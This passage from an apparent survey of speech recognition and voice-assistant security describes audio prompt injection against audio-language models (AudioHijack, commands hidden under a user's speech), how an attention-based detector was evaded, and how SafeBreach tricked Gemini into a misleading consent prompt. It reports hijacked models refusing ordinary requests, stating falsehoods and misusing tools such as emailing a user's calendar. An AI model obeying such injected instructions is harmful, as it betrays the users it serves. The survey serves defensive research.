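The human figures came from an ordinary commercial service, in which one person transcribed each recording and a second corrected it. IBM used three transcribers in parallel and a fourth to check their work, gave the transcribers the whole conversation instead of separate utterances, and chose the best result. The human error rates fell to 5.1% and 6.8%. Microsoft's system had therefore matched a normal professional service, but not the best that people could do.

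Recognisers have since improved a great deal relative to people, at least for English. Patman and Chodroff (2024), in *Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines*, tested native British listeners, wav2vec 2.0 and several versions of Whisper on sentences, some spoken through a cotton face mask, in two kinds of noise. According to a University of Zurich news article, *Automatic Speech Recognition on Par with Humans in Noisy Conditions*, Whisper large-v3 did better than people in every condition except recorded pub noise, where it matched them. Its training data contained more than 500 years of speech.

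de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann (2026), in *Too Good to Be True*, found a larger advantage with 20 listeners from diverse backgrounds. They also passed the noisy recordings through five speech enhancement systems, which try to remove noise. The figures are word accuracy, or 100% minus the word error rate, with negative values counted as zero.

| Listener | Clean | Noisy | Best enhancement | Worst enhancement |
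|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.1% | 85.6% | 81.2% | 69.0% |
| Whisper large-v3 turbo | 98.1% | 94.1% | 91.4% | 77.9% |
| Parakeet | 97.0% | 95.0% | 89.8% | 73.4% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 96.1% | 70.2% | 81.1% | 68.5% |
| QuartzNet | 94.6% | 58.2% | 72.7% | 59.7% |

On clean speech, all five are within four percentage points of each other. In noise, the older recognisers, wav2vec 2.0 and QuartzNet, do worse than the newer ones, which had trained on large amounts of noisy speech. People's scores may slightly understate what they heard, because they had to type out several loosely connected sentences, and even on clean recordings they got about 5% of the words wrong.

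Whisper does less well on other recordings. Hoffner, Weihe and colleagues (2025), in *Hearing deficits of transformer-based ASR for anechoic and spatial signals*, tested it with sentences that audiologists use to diagnose hearing loss. They measured the signal-to-noise ratio at which a listener gets half of the words right. By this standard, the largest Whisper model was mildly hearing impaired on unpredictable American English sentences. It needed a ratio 4.9 dB higher for German, and in rooms with echoes it needed at least 5.9 dB more than people did. Hoffner and colleagues estimate from the difference between the languages that the same model could beat people on American English without echoes.

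Their result for unpredictable sentences is hard to reconcile with Patman and Chodroff's, whose sentences were also hard to predict. The two groups used different sentences and different human standards, so Whisper's rank may depend on such small details. In *Conducting Mission-Critical Voice Experiments with Automated Speech Recognition and Crowdsourcing* (2025), 29 people generally did better than Google's recogniser and two versions of Whisper, though the sets of recordings were fairly small.

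The choice of listener can matter even more. In the loudest noise in Aldholmi's study, Whisper got 55% of the Arabic words right. That was about as many as sighted people with normal hearing (60%), far fewer than blind people (85%) and far more than people with hearing loss who had taken out their hearing aids (25%). The blind and hearing-impaired groups had only ten members each, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

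Some websites have used audio CAPTCHAs as a security test, playing distorted speech that a person should be able to transcribe and a program should not. Noever and McKee (2025) recount in *Moravec's Paradox* how this failed. Programs were solving some of these tests by 2008, and adding more noise hindered people more than programs. In one study, blind users solved a popular version only about 46% of the time.

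Noever and McKee then built harder puzzles from overlapping voices, distorted speech and other sounds. They report that people solved 52% of them and the best model, GPT-4's audio version, solved 6.9%. But the human figure comes from nine volunteers and 23 puzzles, with individual scores from 30% to 83%, while the model attempted 131 puzzles. Elsewhere in the paper they call human performance "near-perfect", which does not fit a score of 52%. The experiment is reasonable evidence that people could still solve some puzzles that defeated models in 2025, but it cannot show how large the gap was.

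### The same score with different mistakes

Stolcke and Droppo found that people and Microsoft's recogniser made similar mistakes. Both made most of their mistakes on short words such as "a", "and" and "it", and speakers who were hard for one tended to be hard for the other. The main exception was that the machine more often mistook "uh", which people say when they want to keep talking, for "uh-huh", which they say to encourage the other person to continue. The machine made this mistake 74 times and people made it 9 times. When visitors to a conference saw a human and a machine transcript side by side, they picked out the human one in 53% of 353 attempts, hardly better than guessing.

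Newer recognisers score about as well as people or better, but their mistakes differ more from people's. In Patman and Chodroff's experiment, people who missed part of a sentence tended to write a fragment, while Whisper tended to write a complete, grammatical sentence and fill the gap with something completely wrong. Aldholmi found the same tendency in Arabic, where missing words made up about half of the sighted listeners' errors but only about a sixth of Whisper's. Most of Whisper's errors were wrong or added words. *Automatic recognition of second language speech in noise* (2024) also reports that Whisper was at least as accurate as people but gave substantially different answers, especially in heavy noise.

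An invented phrase is worse than a gap because it doesn't show the reader that something is missing. In de Oliveira and colleagues' tests, Whisper sometimes repeated itself so much that it made more than 21 errors for every word spoken. They limited the effect of such cases on the average by counting any negative accuracy as zero. This is sensible for comparing systems, but the average then hides a rare, severe fault that a user would notice.

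*ASR ensembling for phoneme intelligibility evaluation of speech anonymizers* (2026) shows how far averages can mislead. It compares people and recognisers on speech altered to disguise the speaker's identity. When scores were averaged over each condition, the recognisers' scores accounted for 98.5% of the variation in people's scores, but for individual clips, a single recogniser's scores accounted for only 12 to 28%. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because scores for one clip vary more by chance. But combining the recognisers raised the figure to between 34 and 44%, so much of the mismatch must come from the peculiarities of each recogniser.

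### What a defence costs real speakers

Many defences against hidden commands deliberately damage the sound, in the hope of removing the command while keeping real speech recognisable. With Eisenhofer and colleagues' masking filter at its strictest setting, the recogniser made about two more errors per hundred words. However, the test used newspaper sentences read aloud, which are easier to recognise than most of what people say at home.

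A defence is likely to do more harm to people whose speech the recogniser already transcribes less accurately. Suppose a defence is equivalent to making every voice 3 dB weaker against the background. Someone speaking American English in a quiet room might be 20 dB above the level at which the recogniser gets half of the words, and would notice no difference. A German speaker in an echoing kitchen might be only 2 dB above it. The defence would put that person 1 dB below that level, and the recogniser would lose most of what they said.

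Cleaning the sound before recognition can also make speech harder to recognise. All five enhancement systems had this effect on de Oliveira and colleagues' noisy recordings, both for people and for the newer recognisers. Parakeet lost between 5 and 22 percentage points, although the same processing usually helped the older recognisers. An engineer who tested such a defence on wav2vec 2.0 could therefore conclude that it improved accuracy, then find that it reduced accuracy after switching to a better recogniser.

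Damaged audio can also make a recogniser output words that nobody said. *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (2025), an analysis of more than 20 recognisers, found that white noise, shifted pitch and stretched timing all increased the rate of hallucinated transcripts. A defence that adds noise could therefore remove an attacker's sentence but cause the recogniser to hallucinate another.

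Retraining on damaged speech can recover much of the lost accuracy, as it did for the filtered version of Kaldi, but mainly for the kinds of speech in the training recordings. Average scores may not show whose speech is recognised poorly. *Talking to Robots* (2025) tested four recognisers on several kinds of speech, including accented, noisy, impaired and spontaneous speech, and found that performance varied significantly. In a small pilot reported in *Automatic Speech Recognition and Acoustic Analysis for Dysarthria Assessment in Telerehabilitation*, Whisper transcribed the speech of people with dysarthria, a loss of control over the muscles used for speech. It did better than most of the untrained listeners for one patient but worse than all of them on whole sentences for another, even though the listeners were not native English speakers.

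## Hidden instructions to audio-language models

When a recogniser finds the wrong words in a sound, it writes a wrong transcript. An audio-language model can do more harm, because it feeds the sound to a general language model that answers or acts on it. If a developer has connected the model to the right tools, it can search the web, download a file or send an email. In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether someone who controls only a recording could trigger such actions. Their small changes to clips of speech, music and other sounds steered the answers of all thirteen models they tried, though on one model the changes worked in only a minority of attempts. They presented the method, AudioHijack, at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2026.

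### How sound reaches the language model

The first voice assistants built on language models were chains of separate programs. A recogniser transcribed what the user said, a language model answered the text, and a third program read the answer aloud. The transcript lost the speaker's tone of voice and any other sounds, and every step added a delay. But a person or a filter could check the transcript before the language model acted on it.

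Newer models have no such record. A language model represents each token of text as a list of numbers, and an audio-language model turns short stretches of sound into the same kind of list. In nine of the thirteen models, a small network converts the encoder's output directly into these lists, so the numbers can take any value. Three others use a codebook, which is a fixed collection of sound patterns. The software finds the pattern nearest to each stretch of sound and passes on only that pattern's number, so the sound becomes a string of tokens, like text. The last model, Kimi-Audio, combines the two designs.

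A codebook works like rounding. If only multiples of 10 are available, 42 and 44 both become 40, and the small difference between them disappears. If all whole numbers are available, they stay different. Coarse rounding may explain why AudioHijack did worst on SpeechGPT, whose codebook has only 1,000 entries. It succeeded there in 15 to 42% of attempts, depending on the behaviour. The other two codebook models have more than 16,300 entries each, and the method worked about as well on them as on the models without codebooks. One model is weak evidence that coarse codebooks help block the attack, and rounding also removes detail that helps a model understand real speech.

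### Requests and recordings in one stream

When a user plays a recorded meeting to an audio-language model and says "Summarise this", the model receives the request and the recording as one sequence of sound and predicts its answer from all of it. If someone in the recording says "delete all the emails", a human secretary knows that the speaker is talking to a colleague. The model has no separate input for instructions, so it has to infer from the content which parts to treat as instructions and which to process. Typing the request helps only partly, because the model still combines the text and the sound before it answers.

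In prompt injection, a third party exploits this by putting instructions in material that the user only wants the model to process. The attacker controls only the recording, does not know what the user will ask, and must avoid alerting the user. In a jailbreak, the users themselves try to get a forbidden answer out of the model, so they control the whole input and do not need to hide the attack from anyone.

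Chen and colleagues describe three settings where this could happen. A user might upload a podcast or video, a participant in an online meeting might play a sound to the note-taking assistant, or an agent might fetch a clip from a website or message on its own. In the last case, there may be no person listening to the clip.

The simplest injection is a spoken instruction in the recording. Hou, He and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Audio Language Models to Audio Injection*, tested five leading models in four scenarios involving malicious audio and found large differences between them. But a user can hear a spoken instruction, and some models are not built to follow speech.

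AudioHijack alters a clip so that a chosen sentence becomes the most probable start of the model's answer, without adding a spoken command. Chen and colleagues calculated the change using the model's own parameters. Like Whisper's decoder, a language model predicts each token partly from the tokens it has already produced. If the answer begins by agreeing to search the web for something, the most likely continuation is the search, whatever the user asked for. Chen and colleagues know of only one earlier study of this kind. That study, from 2023, demonstrated a few cases on two models, with changes that people could easily hear.

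### Competing for attention

The user's request is still there, and it pulls the answer in another direction. For each token it writes, a language model gives every earlier position in the sequence a weight, in a calculation called attention:

*wₖ* = exp(*sₖ*) / (exp(*s*₁) + … + exp(*sₙ*)).

Here *sₖ* is a score for how relevant position *k* is to the next token. The weights always add up to 1, so more weight on the recording leaves less for the rest of the sequence.

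Chen and colleagues examined these weights in Voxtral-Mini, a small model from the French company Mistral AI. With an unaltered recording, the user's request received most of the attention. The same was true of clips prepared for one request and then tried with others, which worked only 18 to 65% of the time. Preparing a clip with many requests raised the success rate above 77% for every behaviour. Rewarding changes that drew more attention to the recording added another 1 to 14 percentage points for clips prepared with many requests, and 11 to 33 points for clips prepared with one. Since the researchers changed the attention deliberately and success rose with it, attention is probably part of the cause.

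The formula may also explain why the attack weakens in long recordings. Suppose each moment of a 15-second altered section gets ten times the weight of an ordinary moment. In a one-minute recording, the section gets 150/(150 + 45), or 77%, of the total weight. In a ten-minute recording, it gets 150/(150 + 585), or 20%. When Chen and colleagues tested 15-second alterations on Google's small Gemma-3n model, the success rate fell from 97% for one-minute recordings to 58% for ten-minute ones. Altering 30 seconds of the ten-minute recordings raised it to 89%. They tested only one behaviour, in which the model claims that it cannot hear the recording.

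### What the headline figure covers

The paper reports average success rates of 79 to 96% on requests that the researchers had not used to prepare the clips. The lowest and highest figures both match task averages for misuse of tools, which was possible on only three of the thirteen models. The researchers tested the other five kinds of misbehaviour on all thirteen, using three other language models to judge the answers, and the averages ranged from 84 to 94%.

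Some results were also weaker than the averages suggest, including those for SpeechGPT and for Voxtral-Mini on the most harmful task. That task was to read the user's calendar and email the entries to a stranger. Ultravox did this in 95% of attempts and Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal in 83%, but Voxtral-Mini did it in only 59%, because it often asked the user to confirm before sending the email.

The rates measure how often one altered clip works with different requests. Chen and colleagues altered one randomly chosen clip for each sentence they wanted a model to produce, then tried it with 100 new requests, so the 13,000 attempts in the main test covered about 130 combinations of a model and a target sentence. The results are strong evidence that the user's wording made little difference, but weaker evidence about how much the choice of recording matters.

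### Microsoft's and Mistral's agents

Chen and colleagues then sent clips to three commercial voice agents over the internet. They had prepared the clips on their own copies of Phi-4-Multimodal and Voxtral-Mini, whose parameters anyone can download. The third agent, Voxtral-Small, uses the same kind of audio encoder as Voxtral-Mini but a different, much larger language model. These are the shares of clips that produced the misbehaviour.

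| Misbehaviour | Phi-4-Multimodal (Microsoft) | Voxtral-Mini (Mistral) | Voxtral-Small (Mistral) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming not to hear the recording | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refusing an ordinary request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| Stating something false, such as that ice cream improves memory | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Giving the user a link chosen by the attacker | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Taking on a persona, such as a pirate | 53% | 71% | 55% |
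| Misusing a tool | 58% | 65% | 41% |

The researchers sent the commercial agent only clips that had succeeded on their local copies, 50 for each behaviour. If 80% of all attempts succeed locally and 65% of those also succeed on the commercial agent, the overall success rate is 52%, assuming the attempts that failed locally would also fail on the agent.

The link is the hardest of these to transfer to Voxtral-Small, probably because a web address works only if every character is right, while a refusal can take almost any wording.

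The attack is limited because the attacker needs a model's parameters. Microsoft and Mistral publish the parameters of models closely related to the ones they host, so an attacker can prepare clips on a copy. Chen and colleagues did not show that their clips work on models whose parameters are secret, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Gemini, and they say that clips still transfer poorly between different families of models.

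Chen and colleagues informed both Mistral and Microsoft. According to Futurism, Mistral did not respond to the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, and Microsoft replied that the study had tested "controlled, direct interactions with the model itself". Microsoft added that developers usually build models into applications, and that it offers them tools for adding further protection. Its description of the study is fair, since the agents had four simple tools and Chen and colleagues say that they did not examine finished products or devices. But Microsoft did not dispute the results in its reply, which leaves users' safety dependent on the protections each developer chooses to add.

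### Whether people would notice

The paper's title calls the changes imperceptible, but this claim rests on computed measures of similarity. No listener confirmed it, and according to the paper's ethics statement, the experiments involved no human subjects.

The changes are disguised as a faint echo, a technique that some of the same researchers had introduced in *AdvReverb* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2024). Chen and colleagues measured similarity by comparing the altered clip with a copy of the original to which they had added an ordinary room echo, rather than with the original itself. The remaining difference was about 29 to 30 dB weaker than the recording, or roughly a thousandth of its energy. This figure measures how closely the disturbance resembles a natural echo. It excludes the echo itself, which could be the most obvious change to someone who knew the original.

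The same choice affects the comparison with older methods, which add noise. Chen and colleagues report an advantage of 2.9 to 7.1 dB over the best of these, but the added noise had no echoing copy as a reference. They also used PESQ, a program that predicts how listeners would rate speech quality on a scale that ends at about 4.5. AudioHijack's speech clips scored 3.16, and the best older method scored 2.23. PESQ therefore predicts a clear improvement, but also some audible loss of quality, even when the clips are compared with the echoing copy.

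Decibel figures like these can be misleading, as Vadillo and Santana found with noise that continued into the silences around a word. An echo should avoid much of this problem because it is loud only right after the sound that caused it. Listeners who do hear it also have little reason to be suspicious, since most recordings made in a room contain some echo.

It is therefore plausible that most people would notice nothing wrong, but only a listening test could settle it. *Hearing Without Noticing?*, a study of attacks on recognisers and voice assistants, played clips to 200 participants, and 55.6% took them for harmless audio. The researchers had chosen the music and shaped the changes to escape attention. Their result was over 20% better than earlier methods, but nearly half of the participants still did not take the clips for harmless audio.

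### Neither ultrasonic nor tested in a room

Many press accounts wrongly described the sound as inaudible. The subheading of La Nación's *Así funciona AudioHijack, capaz de tomar el control de tu IA* refers to frequencies a normal person cannot perceive, although the article itself says the result sounds like natural room echo. Futurism wrote of "inaudible sounds", and Infobae said the human ear cannot detect the signals. The OECD's *Researchers Demonstrate Inaudible Audio Attacks That Hijack AI Voice Assistants* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, has the same error in its title.

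Although such wording suggests an ultrasonic attack, AudioHijack changes the sound within the range of human hearing, because an echo has largely the same frequencies as the sound that produced it. A filter against ultrasound would therefore leave the change intact. AudioHijack also does not depend on the microphone, whereas in an ultrasonic attack like DolphinAttack the microphone creates speech that was not in the air.

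Chen and colleagues gave the clips to the models as files, which is realistic for an uploaded recording or an agent that fetches a video. They did not test another scenario that Futurism raises, in which a video playing in the background takes over a smart speaker or a phone. The sound would then have to pass through a loudspeaker, a room and a microphone, which together made all of Qin and colleagues' nearly inaudible clips fail in simulation. Chen and colleagues' clips could also fail, even though the changes to them resemble echo, because a real room would add its own echo to the one that the researchers calculated.

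### Defences against AudioHijack

Since nobody had designed a defence for this attack, Chen and colleagues adapted existing ones, most of them from work on text.

| Defence | Measured effect |
|---|---|
| Warn the model about injections and show it examples | success fell by less than 7 percentage points, except for refusals and links |
| Ask the model whether its answer fits the user's request | caught 28% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of harmless answers |
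| Hide part of the sound and see how much the prediction changes | ranked an attack above a harmless clip 71 to 85% of the time, where guessing gives 50% |
| Distort the sound slightly and see how much the prediction changes | the same ranking was right less than 60% of the time |
| Measure how attention divides between the recording and the request | caught 93% of attacks, and 98% of its alarms were correct |

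Infobae reports that defences reduce the attack's success by barely 7%, but that figure applies only to the warning, and even with the warning, two of the behaviours were exceptions.

Asking the model to check its own answer worked better on openly malicious answers, such as those that push a link, than on refusals. A refusal or a claim that the recording is empty can look like a normal answer, which makes it hard to detect. The distortion test comes from WaveGuard, a defence for recognisers that compares the transcripts of a clip before and after distortion. An audio-language model has no fixed transcript to compare, and its answers vary, so Chen and colleagues had to use the model's token probabilities instead. These probably vary too much with harmless recordings to reveal an attack.

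Measuring attention worked best because the attack succeeds by drawing the model's attention to the recording. But attackers who know about the detector can make the attack draw less attention. When Chen and colleagues did this, the detector caught only 69% of attacks, while the attack's success rate fell by no more than 10 percentage points.

The detector's 98% also depends on how common attacks are. If half of the test clips were attacks, it wrongly flagged about 1.9% of the harmless ones. At that rate, it would raise about 20 alarms among 1,000 uploaded recordings with a single attack, and 19 of them would be false. The detector reads the model's internal activity, so only someone who runs the model can use it. Users and app developers who reach a commercial agent over the internet would depend on the company to provide it.

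### Commands spoken over the user

An attacker without access to a model's parameters has cruder options. In *Piggybacking on Perception*, a July 2026 preprint, Liu, Li and colleagues played disguised commands while the user was talking. They tested eleven models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4o's audio version, with 200 pairs of requests and hidden commands. The models had access to more than 50 tools, all simulated, so a successful attack left a record but did no damage.

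In the main test, the researchers mixed the two sounds on a computer. The table gives the success rates averaged over the eleven models, with and without a defence that checks for a second speaker.

| Disguise of the command | Success | Success with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound | 81.6% | 34.0% |
| Pulses | 75.5% | 25.1% |
| Foreign language | 72.4% | 29.0% |
| Very high frequencies | 70.6% | 2.3% |
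| Dialect | 56.2% | 18.8% |
| Noise-like texture | 49.0% | 6.2% |
| Fast speech | 42.3% | 20.4% |
| Scrambled spectrum | 33.0% | 2.3% |
| Inverted spectrum | 7.6% | 0.7% |
| Whisper | 5.8% | 0.6% |

The ultrasonic result needs the most caution because the effect arises in a microphone, and audio mixed on a computer does not pass through one. The foreign-language result is the most unusual because the user hears the command clearly but does not understand it. The model can interpret the command because it can process more languages than the user understands.

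Models that carried out more of users' ordinary requests also tended to carry out more of attackers' hidden commands. Gemini 3 Pro carried out 93% of ordinary requests when there was no attack and 69% of the hidden commands, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite carried out 42% and 27%. Across the eleven models, the correlation between the two rates works out at 0.79. Liu and colleagues suggest that better perception makes a model more sensitive to hidden commands, and that a weak model can look safe because it fails at ordinary requests too. Qwen3-Omni-Flash was an exception to the pattern, carrying out 93.5% of ordinary requests but only 45% of the hidden commands.

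These attacks often disrupt the user's own request. When commands played over the user's speech, Gemini 3 Pro completed 41% of requests, down from 93%, and the average for all the models fell from 76% to 25%. Users who missed the command might therefore still notice that the assistant had not done what they asked.

Unlike Chen and colleagues, Liu and colleagues also played commands through the air. From half a metre away, an average of 69% of the commands succeeded when the source was directly in front of the device, and 28% when it was at a right angle. Foreign-language commands succeeded in 10 of 12 cases in a small trial on three models at distances of 2 to 5 metres.

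The researchers also tested the attacks on twenty volunteers from their laboratory, aged 20 to 40, who used a phone with the Doubao AI assistant to check the weather and plan a route, without knowing when or how an attack would come. Few noticed the ultrasonic commands, and the phone carried out about 60% of them. The garbled, noise-like commands often attracted attention. When a command was disguised with dialect or in a similar way, people tended to notice a voice but not understand it. The word "stealthy" in the paper's title covers both commands that people did not hear and commands that they heard but did not understand. Laboratory colleagues may be more alert to odd sounds than the public, or more used to them, so the results are only a rough guide to what other people would notice.

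The defence in the table separates the sound into two tracks and checks whether they come from different speakers. If they do, and the weaker track contains meaningful words, it blocks the instruction. This reduced the attacks' average success rate across the ten disguises from 49% to 14%. Liu and colleagues say that the defence would be less reliable against a recording or a good imitation of the user's voice. It would probably also miss AudioHijack, because those clips contain no second voice.

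The defence's main drawback is that it blocks more harmless instructions when other people are talking. It wrongly blocked at most 1.5% of them against recorded noise from a station, a street, a bus and a park, but 14% in a cafeteria and 35% in a small meeting room with several people talking. Liu and colleagues suggest that the assistant should ask the user to confirm in such cases, though an assistant that takes notes in meetings would have to ask often.

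## What a system that takes orders by sound can rely on

The simplest safeguard for a voice assistant is a person in the room. Carlini and colleagues begin with the idea that an owner who overhears an unwanted command may recognise and cancel it, so an attacker who plays a clear order at a phone will probably be noticed.

A person can stop a garbled command only if they are present, hear the sound, understand it as a command and react before the device does any harm. Suppose somebody is in the room for half of the attempts and reacts in time to half of the commands they understand. In the 2016 tests on phones, people understood 24% of the garbled commands other than "Call 911". The person would stop 0.5 × 0.24 × 0.5, or 6%, of the attempts. Even that estimate is generous, because the listeners in those tests were paid to work out the words.

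The table compares the seven cases by their causes and by how much a bystander could notice.

| Case | Where people and machines diverge | What a person hears | What an attacker must know | Remedy for the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrasonic commands | the microphone turns ultrasound into speech | usually nothing | little beyond the type of device | a filter in front of the microphone |
| Garbled commands | coarse features and a model that tolerates distortion | noise, sometimes with recognisable words | the recogniser's transcripts or, for the least intelligible commands, its parameters | a recogniser that depends on the cues people need |
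| Commands beneath louder sounds | the network responds to details that people can't hear | the original recording, often with some noise | usually the recogniser's parameters | removing inaudible detail and retraining without it |
| Model metamers | the network has learned to ignore differences that matter to people | noise | all the network's parameters | different training, with partial success so far |
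| Invented text and false wake-ups | a decoder or detector accepts weak evidence | silence, noise or other words | nothing, as these happen without an attacker | training on sound without speech, and a stricter second check |
| Speech that only people follow | people fill gaps and follow one voice better | speech they understand | nothing, as these happen without an attacker | broader training, which closes part of the gap |
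| Instructions to audio-language models | requests and recordings enter the model together | an ordinary recording, a faint echo or a second voice | the model's parameters, or very little for a spoken command | a separate route for instructions |

Each remedy covers only some causes. A cover that keeps ultrasound out of a microphone does not block an instruction hidden in a podcast, and a retrained network will still transcribe the speech that ultrasound creates in a microphone. Developers therefore also need safeguards that work whatever the cause.

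### Beeps and lights

A device can beep, vibrate or flash when it accepts a command. Carlini and colleagues considered whether an attacker could hide the beep. A loud noise could cover it, but might startle the owner. The attacker could instead try to cancel the beep by playing an inverted copy of the tone, but Carlini and colleagues concluded that this is nearly impossible, even for an attacker who knows exactly where both ears are. A 1,000 Hz tone has a wavelength of about 34 cm, so the two sounds reinforce each other if one travels 17 cm further. A person's ears are about 17 cm apart, so a tone that is cancelled at one ear can be loud at the other.

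An attacker may not need to hide the beep, because the owner may ignore it. Someone who gives twenty commands a day hears about 7,300 beeps a year, nearly all of them after their own commands. *I'm trying not to get hacked* (2026), a study of how adults with intellectual and developmental disabilities deal with security notices, reports that in most earlier quantitative studies, users dismissed these notices more often than security researchers would like. Some researchers blame habituation, in which people respond less to a notice the more often they see it, and others think people misunderstand the notice.

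Users can easily misunderstand a smart speaker's lights. *Alexa versus Alexa* (2022), a study of attacks in which an Echo carries out commands that it plays itself, surveyed Echo users. Only 27% knew that a green light means a call is in progress, so most would not have realised from the light that an attacker had started one. The sound that marks when a speaker starts and stops listening may also be switched off. A journalist describes having to turn it on for Google speakers in Android Authority's *This is the first setting I change on any Google smart speaker* (2022).

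European rules may soon require some signal of this kind. *Cybersecurity requirements for smart home general purpose virtual assistants* (2026), a draft from ETSI, one of the EU's three official standards organisations, requires a light or sound in real time whenever an assistant does more with captured audio than check it for a trigger such as a wake word. The draft supplies technical details that the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, leaves out. The approval process should run from September to November 2026, according to CADE's *ETSI opens approval process for 17 standards*, and the law takes full effect in December 2027, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support Cyber Resilience Act*.

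The required signal shows that the assistant is processing sound, but not which command it recognised. A spoken "unlocking the front door" would tell the owner that. Either signal helps only if somebody notices it and can still undo the action, which is rarely possible once a message has been sent.

### Rejecting commands that nobody spoke

A detector, unlike a beep, works even when nobody is paying attention. ETSI's *Cyber Security for Consumer Internet of Things; Requirements for Smart Voice-controlled Device* (2024) requires a device to "validate the voice input to filter out hidden voice commands" and respond only to human voices. Its definition of a hidden command covers sounds outside the range of hearing, speech obscured by noise and inputs designed to fool a particular model. But it does not specify a method or a minimum accuracy, so a manufacturer could claim to meet the requirement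 using a very weak detector.

Carlini and colleagues tried two approaches in 2016. The first was a filter that discards a random share of the audio samples before the recogniser receives them. They reasoned that a recogniser can only just understand a garbled command, so a little more damage should make the command unrecognisable but leave clear speech understandable. They tested the filter with Google's recogniser on 16,440 normal recordings and 27,589 garbled ones.

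| Samples kept | Garbled commands transcribed correctly | Fall in accuracy on normal speech |
|---|---|---|
| All | 41.74% | none |
| 92% | 26.60% | 1.06% |
| 80% | 7.49% | 14.35% |

The gentler filter setting barely harmed normal speech, but it reduced the number of successful garbled commands by only about a third. The harsher one stopped most of them, but it harmed normal speech to a degree that Carlini and colleagues call likely unacceptable for people who depend on voice. Neither setting matched their claim that such filters can spare normal speech while "effectively eliminating hidden voice commands".

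Their second approach was a classifier, a small statistical model that uses measurements of the sound to label each recording as normal or garbled. It caught 99.8% of the garbled commands and wrongly rejected 0.2% of the normal ones. The test was fairly easy because the same procedure had produced the garbled commands for both training and testing. The classifier flagged only 69.3% of 51 white-box commands, a kind it had not trained on. Wu, Xu and colleagues later evaded classifiers of this type in *HVAC* (2021).

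Even an error rate of 0.2% matters for a large service. If a million users each give one genuine command a day, the classifier refuses 2,000 of them.

For someone who gives twenty commands a day, 0.2% means one refusal every 25 days, which most people would tolerate. But the errors may not fall evenly. Carlini and colleagues also ran the classifier on 569 recordings of people with different accents, and it wrongly rejected 0.8% of them. That is four times the earlier rate, though only four or five recordings. Suppose the million daily commands come from 50,000 people, and all the errors fall on the 1% whose speech is least like the training recordings. Each of those 500 people would lose four of their twenty commands every day, while the service's average would still be 0.2%.

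A device can make these errors less serious by asking for confirmation instead of refusing outright. A false alarm then delays the user by a few seconds, so the manufacturer can make the detector more sensitive.

### Recognising the owner

Speaker verification compares the voice in a command with stored samples of the owner's voice. ETSI's 2024 specification recommends that users be able to switch it on, and says that it should recognise "the user's unique voice". But *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) argues that voices are not unique imprints of their speakers. It traces the modern forensic use of the word "voiceprint" to a 1962 article that promoted comparing pictures of speech, and notes that US federal law still lists a "voice print" as unique biometric data.

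A voice verifier can be useful even if voices aren't unique, but it needs a threshold for how similar two voices must be to count as a match. A strict threshold may lock out an owner with a cold, while a loose one may admit a sibling or an imitation. In ultrasonic experiments in 2017, synthetic voices woke Siri, which showed how loose the threshold could be. Carlini and colleagues had already cited an imitation of President George W. Bush's voice made from as little as ten minutes of his speech. They left open whether a command could be both garbled and recognisable as the owner's. In 2019, Abdullah and colleagues showed that it could, using garbled clips that speaker-identification systems still attributed to the original speakers.

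Verification also has practical drawbacks. If the device keeps rejecting its owner, the owner may switch verification off. Everyone in the household has to record voice samples, and some will not bother. Carlini and colleagues point out that a public kiosk for visually impaired people can't use verification, because it has no earlier recordings of its users' voices.

The main American standard for logging in to computer systems is NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025). According to *New NIST Identity Proofing and Authentication 'Bible' Out*, a summary by the security vendor Outseer, the standard does not allow a biometric (body-based) feature to be the only proof of identity. Under that rule, a system would have to combine a matching voice with something else, such as the owner's phone.

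### Keeping recordings from giving orders

An assistant could also treat some sound only as content to summarise or translate, and not follow any commands in it. This is easiest when the software can identify the source of the sound, as it can when a user uploads a file, an agent fetches a video or a speaker plays something itself. An Echo that acts on its own output, as in *Alexa versus Alexa*, is not using the fact that it is playing the sound.

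Warning an audio-language model about orders in recordings did little to stop AudioHijack, so the software that controls the model's tools has to restrict what the model can do. For example, once the model has processed an outside recording, that software could refuse to send an email until the user approves it. The drawback is that users who upload their own instructions as a voice memo will have to confirm them.

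Sound from a microphone is much harder to sort by source. The same microphone may pick up a neighbour's television, a colleague on a conference call and the owner, and the software has to infer which is which from the sound itself.

Google had introduced a restriction like this for text in Gemini, its AI assistant. *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026), a report by the security company SafeBreach, describes how Gemini handled instructions hidden in text messages. When a user asks Gemini to read out new notifications, the model processes text that anyone with the user's number could have written. Google had blocked such text from triggering tools directly. It had also blocked a delayed version, in which the message tells Gemini to act when the user next says something like "yes" or "thanks". SafeBreach's researcher tried the delayed version repeatedly, and Gemini refused every time. However, Gemini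 would still open a window if it had first asked the user and the user had agreed, so the protection depended on the user's consent.

### What a "yes" refers to

If a device asks for spoken consent and the right answer is always "yes", an attacker can include a "yes" in the same recording as the command. Carlini and colleagues therefore considered challenges with changing answers. If the device asks the user to repeat three random digits, a recording made in advance has only a one in a thousand chance of containing the right ones. But if the attacker also has a program listening nearby, perhaps on another phone, it can transcribe the digits and speak them back.

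Audio CAPTCHAs, the distorted-speech tests described earlier, are meant to be hard for programs to answer. Carlini and colleagues collected 50 challenges from each of two popular services and gave them to Google's recogniser. It perfectly transcribed more than two thirds of one service's challenges and more than half of the other's. On about 80% of the challenges from either service, it made errors in at most three characters out of ten. One service also accepted answers that were almost correct, because people found its challenges difficult too. Recognisers have improved since then, so making a challenge harder to hear is now even less likely to help. A clear challenge still stops a command in an advert or a video, because a recording cannot respond to what the device asks.

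Changing the answer does not help when the real owner agrees to the wrong question. SafeBreach got past Google's restriction this way. In one demonstration, Gemini displayed a question about opening a window but asked aloud only whether the user was still there. The user said "yes", and Gemini opened the window. In another version, Gemini spoke the dangerous question in a language the user did not know, then asked a harmless one in English.

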